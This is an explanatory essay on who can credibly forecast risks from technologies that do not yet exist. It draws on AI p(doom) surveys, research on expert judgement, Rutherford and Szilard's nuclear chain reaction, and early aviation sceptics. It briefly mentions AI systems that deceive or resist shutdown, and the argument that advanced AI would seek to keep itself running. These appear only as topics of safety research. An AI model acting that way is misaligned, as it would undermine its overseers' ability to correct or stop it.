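# Who counts as an expert on the risks of a technology that does not yet exist

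## What would make someone an expert on a danger nobody has yet seen?

Technological risk forecasting means judging what harm a technology could do before it has done any, and often before anyone has built it. Physicists faced that task with nuclear energy, engineers with aircraft and rockets, and biologists with genetic engineering. The current case is artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems are already in wide use, but the catastrophe in dispute has never happened. Most of the forecasting studies define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and several groups claim to know how likely it is.

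Weather forecasters can earn authority in a way that none of those groups can, because every day for years they give a chance of rain and learn within a day whether it rained. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of research on how people become good at judgement, Larrick and Feiler (2015) count weather forecasters among the clearest successes. When meteorologists gave rain a 90% chance, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in general are right about 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure of a prediction. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% may wait decades for a single outcome, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to check the forecast.

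*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists several estimates of the probability that AI ends in existential disaster, informally called "p(doom)". They include 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the same kind of neural network, so a gap in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

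### Builders, risk specialists and generalists

The researchers and engineers who build AI systems know what present methods can do, which ideas have already failed and what their colleagues will try next. Many of them know less about the arguments that AI could be dangerous. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence, a central argument in AI safety, holds that advanced systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

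Builders also have money and reputation at stake, though it is hard to say whether this leads them to overstate or understate the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the probability of doom at roughly 10–25% in interviews, while their companies continue to develop AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some chief executives of warning about doom because they hope for regulation that would shut out their competitors.

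Specialists in the risk study how AI could go wrong. Some work at universities and institutes and others at AI companies, so a specialist may also be an insider. They have spent the most time on the possible routes to catastrophe and the objections to each. In Field's survey, they were slightly less familiar than their colleagues with the harder parts of machine learning, and far more worried. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

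Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the safety concepts least well, and takes this as a reason to teach those concepts more widely. But people may also study the concepts because they already find the danger plausible, while those who find it silly work on something else. That would be a selection effect, meaning that the people who know the concepts are not a fair sample of those who could have judged the danger. The survey is weak evidence in any case, because only one in ten of those invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

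Generalists forecast across many subjects without specialist training in most of them. The best known are superforecasters, whom researchers pick out for unusually accurate past forecasts, mostly on questions settled within a year or two. They have a track record that anyone can check, and they tend to be good at changing their minds by the right amount. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, measured this skill in political experts, comparing "hedgehogs", who lean on one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many. When events surprised them, the foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and the hedgehogs by 19%. The foxes were still experts on politics, so the result is evidence for a style of thinking more than for generalists as a group. On AI, a generalist may also be unable to tell a strong technical argument from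 a weak one.

### When experience turns into skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in professional judgement, while Gary Klein admired professional judgement and spent much of his career studying its successes. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, and that it worked. Other researchers in that tradition studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman's formative experience was interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt certain he could see how each would turn out, and he continued to feel that way even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

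Kahneman and Klein (2009), two psychologists who had expected to disagree, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that experience yields trustworthy intuition only when two conditions hold. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. There are probably such signs before a burning building collapses, but not before a share price moves, because traders have already acted on any public information that would have predicted the change. Second, the person needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

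Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients and made his hunches come true. Warnings about technology can lead to the opposite mistake. If a warning leads people to take precautions that work, the disaster never comes and the person who gave the warning looks foolish.

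The idea that skill depends on the task as well as the person goes back to *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992). Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Most of the unsuccessful groups have to predict what people will do, while most of the successful ones judge things.

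Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. People are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell which are which. Physicists were listed among the successes for solving problems in physics, but Ernest Rutherford still dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

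### How the three groups measure up

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) applied Shanteau's list of task features to predictions of when machines will match human thinking. They found that only one feature clearly favoured the forecasters, namely that everyone expects some errors. The rest looked daunting, above all the lack of feedback.

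The same paper repeats an earlier, incorrect finding that AI experts and non-experts give indistinguishable dates. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The researchers had apparently misread the column as recording whether the person was an expert, and Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and others were counted in both groups. The case against expert dates therefore rests on the nature of the task rather than on proof that experts do no better than anyone else.

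Builders do get quick, clear feedback on whether a program runs or a new method beats the old one, but they are less reliable when they reason from there to tasks nobody has tried. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these. Between them they had designed computers and founded information theory, and nobody had better credentials. Machines that use language fluently took more than sixty years to develop. Ten years after the proposal, Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who judged the technology as a philosopher, correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by all reasonable measures the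 Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. But they chose their cases for fame, and his success is weak evidence of how well outsiders predict in general.

Risk specialists can now test existing systems for deception or resistance to shutdown and get feedback within days, but only about those systems. No specialist has had any practice judging whether a much more capable system would behave the same way, or whether anyone would die as a result.

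Generalists come closest to meeting the second condition, practice with feedback, because they answer many questions and learn their scores. They have more trouble with the first, which requires valid cues to learn from. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting to have practically none, and if they are right, practice on short-term questions will not help much with a question about the year 2100.

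Kahneman and Klein's two conditions concern intuition, and people can also know of a danger without having lived through it. An engineer can calculate the load at which a new bridge will fall. Larrick and Feiler point out that societies learn as well as individuals, so nobody now has to find out in person which mushrooms are poisonous. Where calculation or inherited knowledge is enough, the two conditions don't have to be met. But many predictions about AI, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, are arguments with gaps that experts fill with their own judgement. The conditions apply to that judgement, and some parts of the problem require much more of it than others.

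### Four questions inside one

An estimate of catastrophe contains answers to at least four questions: whether anyone can build the technology, when they will, what harm it could do, and how people will respond. With a deadline attached, the first two merge into one probability, and the whole becomes a product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(someone builds it in time) × P(it could cause a catastrophe, if built) × P(people fail to prevent one, if it could)

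Suppose one forecaster puts these probabilities at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which multiply to 3.6%. A second forecaster who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 0.6 gets 21.6%. The two agree completely about the technology, but their estimates of the danger differ sixfold because they expect different things of governments and companies. *The Economics of p(doom)* also uses four component probabilities, though different ones, and describes its figures as rough guesses, loosely tied to what experts have said.

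Whether a technology is possible is mostly a question for science and engineering, so the people who build technology are better placed than others to answer it. They are more credible when they say something can be built than when they say it can't, because one working prototype proves that it is possible, while only a law of nature could prove that it isn't. Some of the dispute over what is possible still lies outside engineering. Fisher and Severini show that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree about whether intelligence can exist without biology.

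Predicting when a technology will arrive requires knowledge of investment, trends and how earlier technologies developed. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress by "grind", which more money and labour reliably produce, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is fairly predictable. As an example of insight, they cite the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open since the nineteenth century, and ask how anyone would predict when it would be solved. Trends can also mislead. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, in the 1900s, took the rate at which coal output doubled, applied it to technology and then to thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

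Judging the possible harm from a technology requires knowing about what it threatens as well as the technology itself. An epidemiologist knows more than a gene-editing researcher about how far an engineered virus would spread. The specialists study the possible harm from AI, and much of their work consists of arguments that others can inspect. For example, Steve Omohundro's paper on "AI drives" argues that most advanced systems would develop certain dangerous tendencies. Armstrong and colleagues judge it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen.

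How people will respond is a question about politics, law, business and public opinion. Historians and generalists are as qualified to answer it as laboratory scientists, and Shanteau found experts weakest on this kind of question. The answer also affects the other three questions. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AI will transform everything creates pressure to develop it first, so a forecast about the technology can change how fast it arrives.

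### Base rates, comparison classes, calibration and deference

Four ideas from forecasting recur in the argument over AI. The first is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 3 of the last 100 launches of a rocket failed, the base rate of failure is 3%. Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for what is special about the case. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, but the history is short and the systems have kept changing, so this record is only weak evidence that the probability is low.

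Forecasters borrow a base rate from a set of similar past cases, called the comparison class, and have to decide which cases count as similar. Someone who classes AI with other software will find hardly any mass deaths, while someone who classes it with the arrival of a more capable species will find many extinctions. Field's respondents divided in roughly this way, with one cluster thinking of AI as a controllable tool and the other as something closer to a species.

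Armstrong and colleagues complain that people seldom justify such groupings except by saying that they seem plausible, and they suggest checking whether the pattern would survive if history had gone a little differently. They apply this test to the economist Robin Hanson's idea that the shifts to hunting, then farming, then industry form a series that can be used to date the next revolution. If Europe had had less coal, industry might have come much later and the series would give a different date, so the pattern depends on accidents of history.

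Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about nine in ten of the days given a 90% chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many questions with known outcomes, especially when the events are unlikely. Suppose two people disagree over whether a disaster has a 10% or a 1% chance of happening in each trial. If the true figure is 10%, the chance of seeing no disaster in *n* independent trials is 0.9 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% only at the 29th trial. Nobody can collect 29 trials of a catastrophe that can happen only once. Forecasters can therefore show calibration only on other questions, and a large part of the disagreement between AI specialists and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on extinction was over whether that calibration carries over.

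Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it, apart from the arguments given. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient who accepts a diagnosis because it comes from a doctor. Governments also defer. In 2023, Hinton and many other researchers signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the world to take the warning seriously because it came loudest from the developers themselves. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres mistook the signatories for the whole profession, which was deeply divided.

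People usually choose which expert to defer to by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy, using six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own subject, then answered the questions. They agreed closely about who would do best, with self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlating at 0.85, even though in some workshops most of them had only just met. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant in any workshop. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and at most ten questions, so the study could have missed a modest link, and in most workshops the more highly rated people were slightly more accurate.

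## What did physicists foresee about nuclear energy?

In 1933 no nuclear physicist was more eminent than Ernest Rutherford. He had discovered the atomic nucleus, and he ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where his colleagues had recently discovered the neutron and split atoms with a machine for the first time. On 11 September he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected power from the atom was talking "moonshine". Less than twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and people still quote the remark as an example of an expert misjudging his own subject.

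How badly Rutherford misjudged atomic energy depends on which report one reads. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), a history of what scientists expected from atomic energy, quotes the *New York Times*, in which Rutherford called it moonshine to think atomic energy usable "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A cable to his native New Zealand dropped those qualifiers, and the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford goes further in a passage from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, reprinted in the notes to Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). There he doubts that anyone can control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value, and adds that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

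He may have said both things in the same speech. The version with "ever" was false, but the qualified version remained true for another five years.

The physics behind the remark was sound. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, two of Rutherford's staff, fired protons at lithium. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so a proton must move fast to enter a nucleus. When one did, the lithium nucleus broke into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electronvolts per molecule. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in 100 million million electronvolts for every 17 million released, or roughly six million times as much. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a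 physics blog, compares producing energy this way to making antimatter in a particle accelerator to fuel an engine.

Several American scientists, including Isidor Rabi of Columbia University, told reporters that they agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, was less sure and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, refused to believe that physicists had finished discovering new principles. Sheldon's objection was the best one, because Rutherford's calculation covered only processes that physicists already knew.

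### Insiders disagreed from the start

Insiders, meaning people who work in the field a technology would come from, had been arguing about atomic energy for thirty years. In 1902 Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked out the nature of radioactivity with Rutherford in Montreal, pointed to the enormous energy of radioactive substances. A year later he described the Earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might lack only a detonator. He also noticed that a radioactive atom does not set off its neighbours when it breaks up, as each part of an ordinary explosive does. In 1915 he was still convinced that someone would find a way to release the energy, though he had no idea how.

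Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms at the Cavendish, knew that four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.8% more than one helium atom. By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², turning hydrogen into helium would convert the missing mass into energy. Aston calculated in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He also considered whether the reaction might run out of control and detonate all the water on Earth, but judged the chance too remote to take seriously. Wartime physicists later had a similar worry and calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Aston compared people who wanted to suppress the research to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food.

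Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, used Aston's own data in 1928 to argue that there was little nuclear energy to release. He reasoned that only the heaviest elements would give off energy by breaking up, and that they account for less than 1% of all matter. Two years later he wrote that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". Badash and colleagues identify two flaws in the argument. Millikan ignored the joining of light nuclei, which Aston had described, and 1% of the Earth's crust is a great deal of material.

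Physicists disagreed no less in the 1930s. In December 1934 a Pittsburgh newspaper reported that Albert Einstein considered attempts to release the atom's energy fruitless. He compared the existing method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. A year later Frédéric Joliot-Curie, accepting a Nobel Prize for discovering artificial radioactivity, predicted that researchers would learn to set off explosive nuclear reactions that spread like chemical chain reactions. Within weeks Niels Bohr, whose institute in Copenhagen was a centre of nuclear theory, told the Royal Danish Academy that practical use of nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Einstein and Bohr had also won Nobel Prizes, so a layman who deferred to a laureate could have ended up with either view.

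The Soviet theorist Lev Landau gave the best answer on record. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that if anyone ever found a reaction that started with neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled this exchange in a volume published in 1979, and hindsight may have made Landau's answer sound more prescient than it was.

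The optimists were also wrong about some things. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and in 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. Soddy's general prediction came true, but through a process he never described.

Badash and colleagues attribute the failure to see that route to an assumption both sides shared. Every known reaction of a heavy nucleus chipped off something small, at most a helium nucleus, so nobody was prepared to believe that one could break into large pieces. There was at least one exception. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested in 1934 that neutrons might be breaking uranium nuclei into large pieces, but she offered no experiment to support the idea and physicists ignored her.

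### Did Rutherford privately expect a weapon?

The historian of science John G. Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford did not mean what he said. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin attributes the later dismissals to "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating new weapon.

Some evidence suggests that Rutherford took the danger seriously. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* treats this as a real fear. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey believed Rutherford was acting on an intuition, but Badash and colleagues think it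 could equally have been idle chatter. The story did not reach print until 1961, although the writer who published it said Hankey had confirmed it.

The third piece of evidence is a lecture that Rutherford gave in January 1936. He repeated that accelerators used more energy than they yielded, but added that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had recently shown that slow neutrons transform nuclei far better than fast ones. The lecture shows that Rutherford had an open mind about neutrons. It also counts against the idea that he had a policy of disguising his views, because he gave it in public and *Nature* printed it, so other physicists could read which route looked most promising.

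One of Rutherford's private letters also fits Jenkin's theory poorly. In 1922 he told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. He added that he slept soundly. He could have changed his mind later, but Badash and colleagues give a more likely explanation of the same evidence, one that doesn't assume he kept a secret. In their account, Rutherford saw no way to gain energy from any known process, disliked loose speculation, and hedged a little because he knew he could be wrong.

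### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had taught at the University of Berlin, fled Germany in 1933 and spent his first months in London helping other refugees find posts. He had never worked in nuclear physics. In 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and had enjoyed it as fiction. Then he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper. Szilard later said the answer came to him while he was crossing a street, though historians dispute the exact date.

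His idea starts from the fact that a neutron has no electric charge. A nucleus does not repel it, so even a slow neutron can get in, and nobody has to use energy to accelerate it. If an element's nucleus gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would enter two more nuclei and produce four, then eight. Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian who later worked on the bomb, said in an interview for Web of Stories that there would be a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. About eighty doublings would be enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter has to supply only the first neutron, so Rutherford's calculation no longer applies.

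Some neutrons are always lost because they escape or other atoms absorb them. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another. After *n* steps, one neutron has become *k* to the power *n*. After fifty steps, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about five if *k* is 0.9 but grow to more than a hundred thousand if *k* is 1.1. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of material but escape only through its surface. Doubling the width of a ball multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a larger ball loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At some size *k* reaches 1 and the reaction sustains itself. Physicists call the amount of material needed the critical mass, a concept Szilard believed he was the first to develop.

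In the spring of 1934 Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, which he later assigned to the Admiralty to keep it secret. Neither he nor anyone else knew of an element that could sustain such a reaction. His favourite candidate was beryllium. According to the published figures, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so it should release energy if something triggered its breakup. But the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable.

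The patent also relied on heavy neutrons, made of two or four ordinary ones bound together, which no experiment had shown to exist. In one example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one, and a beryllium nucleus then absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one. Each step leaves only one particle to continue the chain, so the reaction could never grow. In another example, beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, which would let the chain grow, but that reaction consumes energy.

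An early version of the application also discussed chains of ordinary neutrons and named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain them. Szilard was right about uranium, but his reason for choosing it was poor. He pointed out that it decays by itself, giving off helium nuclei, but many elements that do this don't split when a neutron hits them.

### Was it reasonable to dismiss him?

The physicists Szilard spoke to were not interested. Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard also called on Rutherford and, as he told Teller, got himself thrown out of the office. At that meeting he seems to have proposed a chain reaction that used protons and helium nuclei, and Rutherford knew from his own experiments how rarely those particles hit a nucleus.

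There is a strong case that dismissing Szilard was reasonable. His scheme depended on a kind of reaction that nobody had observed, and he had no evidence that any element would undergo it. Most of the details he supplied were wrong. Readers who know about fission can see that the neutron chain, the critical size and the word "uranium" were the parts worth keeping, but a reader in 1935 had no way to tell.

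Szilard's defenders can fairly reply that few physicists can have read the patent, so its errors don't explain why they were uninterested. Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that double neutrons might exist, and the mistake about beryllium came from the specialists who had measured the masses. Inventors also draft patents broadly to stop rivals from working around them, which can make a patent look more confused than its author was. The careful experimenters were also making a larger mistake. When Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, it split the nucleus but thought that it had probably made new, heavier elements.

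These replies show that Szilard was no crank, but not that his idea was likely to work, given what anyone knew in 1934. The decision not to test the idea is harder to defend than the doubts about it. Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements and estimated the cost at £2,000. The chemist Michael Polanyi, whom a possible backer consulted, thought that someone ought to do the experiment, but Szilard never got the money. Even someone who thought the idea improbable could have considered the test worth £2,000. On the other hand, the search might have revealed fission in the mid-1930s and given Germany several more years to work on a bomb before the war.

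Szilard lost faith too. He tested indium, his last promising candidate, and found it would not work. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

### How physicists reacted to fission

That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Frisch called this fission. When he told Bohr, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools.

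A chain reaction also required the splitting nucleus to release neutrons. Frisch didn't think of this until a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it, and he then reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible because uranium deposits still existed. Rutherford had reassured Smithells with almost the same argument. The argument fails because engineers can purify and arrange uranium in ways that are unlikely to occur in the ground.

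Physicists who had already considered a self-sustaining nuclear reaction saw at once that fission might make one possible. On 25 January 1939, John Dunning and two colleagues at Columbia detected the energy of fission, and Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that if fission released neutrons, they would make possible the self-sustaining reaction he had been considering since 1932–35. Szilard, who had by then moved to New York, cabled London to say that the Admiralty should disregard his letter.

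When Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper, his Berkeley colleague J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theorist who later led the laboratory that designed the bomb, "proved" to him that it was impossible, using an argument about the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. A few hours later, Alvarez showed him the pulses from splitting uranium on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that neutrons should come out as well, and soon he was talking about power plants and bombs. His expertise had helped him argue convincingly for a false conclusion, but it also let him see what the new evidence meant faster than almost anyone. The story comes from Alvarez's memory, but the part about bombs is supported by a letter Oppenheimer wrote that February, in which he speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might well blow itself up.

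Fermi, by then also at Columbia, was more sceptical. Szilard asked Rabi to warn him that fission probably released neutrons, that bombs might follow and that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, and he said there was only a "remote possibility" of neutrons and a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi, who had sided with Rutherford in 1933, objected that ten per cent is not remote when people may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book that warns of extinction from AI, retells the story.

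The ten per cent figure rests on Szilard's recollection, which he taped some twenty years later and his widow helped to edit. Badash and colleagues date Fermi's "Nuts!" to about 1 February 1939 and present it as his answer to the proposal for secrecy, without giving a number. Even if Szilard remembered the figure exactly, it was Fermi's probability for a chain reaction. A bomb would have required a further step, and deaths several more. The outcome doesn't prove that ten per cent was too low, since events with that probability sometimes happen. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

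By March, experiments by Szilard's team, Fermi's team and Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had all confirmed that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, according to *Leo Szilard*, a profile from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Fermi changed his position and agreed to delay publication, but the delay ended when the French published. In December 1942, in Chicago, he ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

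Physicists then argued about whether anyone could build a bomb. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. On 16 April 1939 he told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough of it was out of the question, because it would take "the entire efforts of a country". The United States then spent two billion dollars on the bomb project. Bohr understood how hard the job would be but misjudged what a government at war would be willing to do, which his knowledge of physics did little to help him predict.

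Physicists also got the engineering wrong. Peierls published a paper on the critical mass in 1939 because he thought it very unlikely that anyone would separate the uranium-235. The next spring, he and Frisch calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of it, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons. Szilard expected a bomb to be too heavy for an aeroplane and doubted that nuclear power would ever pay. According to Badash and colleagues, most nuclear physicists in 1939 assumed that a weapon, if anyone made one, would be the work of the next generation, but it was made within six years.

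### Was Szilard an outsider?

In 1933 Szilard was only loosely an outsider, although people sometimes tell his story as that of an outsider who saw what the experts missed. He was new to nuclear physics, but he was a trained physicist who had lectured in Berlin and shared patents with Einstein. By the autumn of 1934 he was an insider. He and T. A. Chalmers, working at a London hospital, had shown that radium's gamma rays knock neutrons out of beryllium, and had found a method of separating isotopes that is still named after them. Herbert Anderson, a physicist on Fermi's team, later credited Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years before Fermi built one. Szilard's case shows what a newcomer from a neighbouring field can add, but it is little evidence about people with no training in the subject.

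Wells had much less training in the subject, and he foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But he took his physics from Soddy, so his success depended on believing the right expert. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected people to release the atom's energy one day, but in 1924 he thought they would travel to the Moon first.

The form of a forecast seems to have mattered more than the forecaster's field. Millikan said that people were powerless to do titanic damage, and Rutherford, according to Eve, said that commercial atomic energy would probably never come. Both were wrong. Soddy and Joliot-Curie correctly said that the energy would come, but neither could say when or how, so nobody could have planned around their predictions. Landau and Szilard said what would have to be true for it to come. Experimenters could tell from this which measurement would change the answer, and in 1939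 three teams made that measurement within about two months of hearing about fission.

Forecasts of this kind are also less likely to be wrong. If no element had released extra neutrons, Landau would not have been mistaken, because he never said how likely such an element was to exist. Anyone deciding in 1934 how much to worry, or how much to spend on a search, needed that probability too, and no physicist had good grounds for giving one.

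## What did scientists and engineers foresee about aircraft and rockets?

The best-known scientific argument against the aeroplane was a correct calculation that did not cover the method that worked, as was Rutherford's argument against atomic power. Simon Newcomb, the most eminent American astronomer of his day, published it in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and again in the *Independent*, a New York weekly, on 22 October 1903. Eight weeks after the second article, Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, flew an aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

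Newcomb spent his career calculating the motions of the Moon and planets, and he had no experience of building things that fly. Other sceptics had engineering experience. Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics who had also helped to lay the Atlantic telegraph cable, turned down an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society in 1896, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He gave no calculation. Rear Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, wrote in the *North American Review* of December 1901 that attempts to imitate the birds took people "to the verge of the chimerical". Melville knew more about engines than Newcomb did, but he worked with steam engines for warships, which can carry far heavier machinery than aeroplanes can.

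On 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac, the *New York Times* published an unsigned editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, that put a working machine one to ten million years away. The writer, who was at least half joking, guessed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and assumed that mathematicians and mechanics would be much slower than nature. The writer also argued, more seriously, that wood, iron and canvas never quite match an engineer's calculations, and that a flying machine would tolerate less error than most machines.

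### Newcomb's scaling argument

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger machine has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of its wing carries twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

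The arithmetic is right. But a heavier load on each square foot of wing doesn't keep a machine on the ground, because the machine can fly faster. In steady flight, with the wing at a given angle,

weight = constant × wing area × speed²

If the weight on each square foot doubles, the square of the speed has to double too, so the speed rises by √2, or about 1.4. Drag grows in step with weight, so it rises eightfold. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the larger machine needs about eleven times the power (8 × 1.4). Newcomb reckoned that doubling the size of an engine would give more than four times the power but less than eight. He had found a real handicap that grows with size, but the size at which flight becomes impossible also depends on the design, the engine and the speed a pilot can manage, and he had to make assumptions about each.

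Newcomb assumed that inventors would enlarge a flying machine without changing its shape. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, pointed out that they could instead do the equivalent of joining many small machines together. Newcomb accepted this in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), which reprints his writing on flight, but asked how anyone would combine the small machines' forces. The Wrights used two wings, one above the other, made of cloth over a light wooden frame and braced with wire. Most of the space inside such a machine is empty air, so its weight need not grow as fast as its volume.

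Newcomb imagined aircraft powered by a steam engine or an electric battery. By 1903 cars were running on petrol engines, and the Wrights' mechanic built them one that produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds.

Newcomb wrote that a flat surface ten feet square might have to travel at a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. He asked how the pilot would ever stop, since "once he stops he falls a dead mass". The Wrights' wings had about five times that area and were curved to give more lift at a given speed. According to Fred Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, Wilbur flew 24 miles in just over 38 minutes in October 1905. That is about 55 feet per second.

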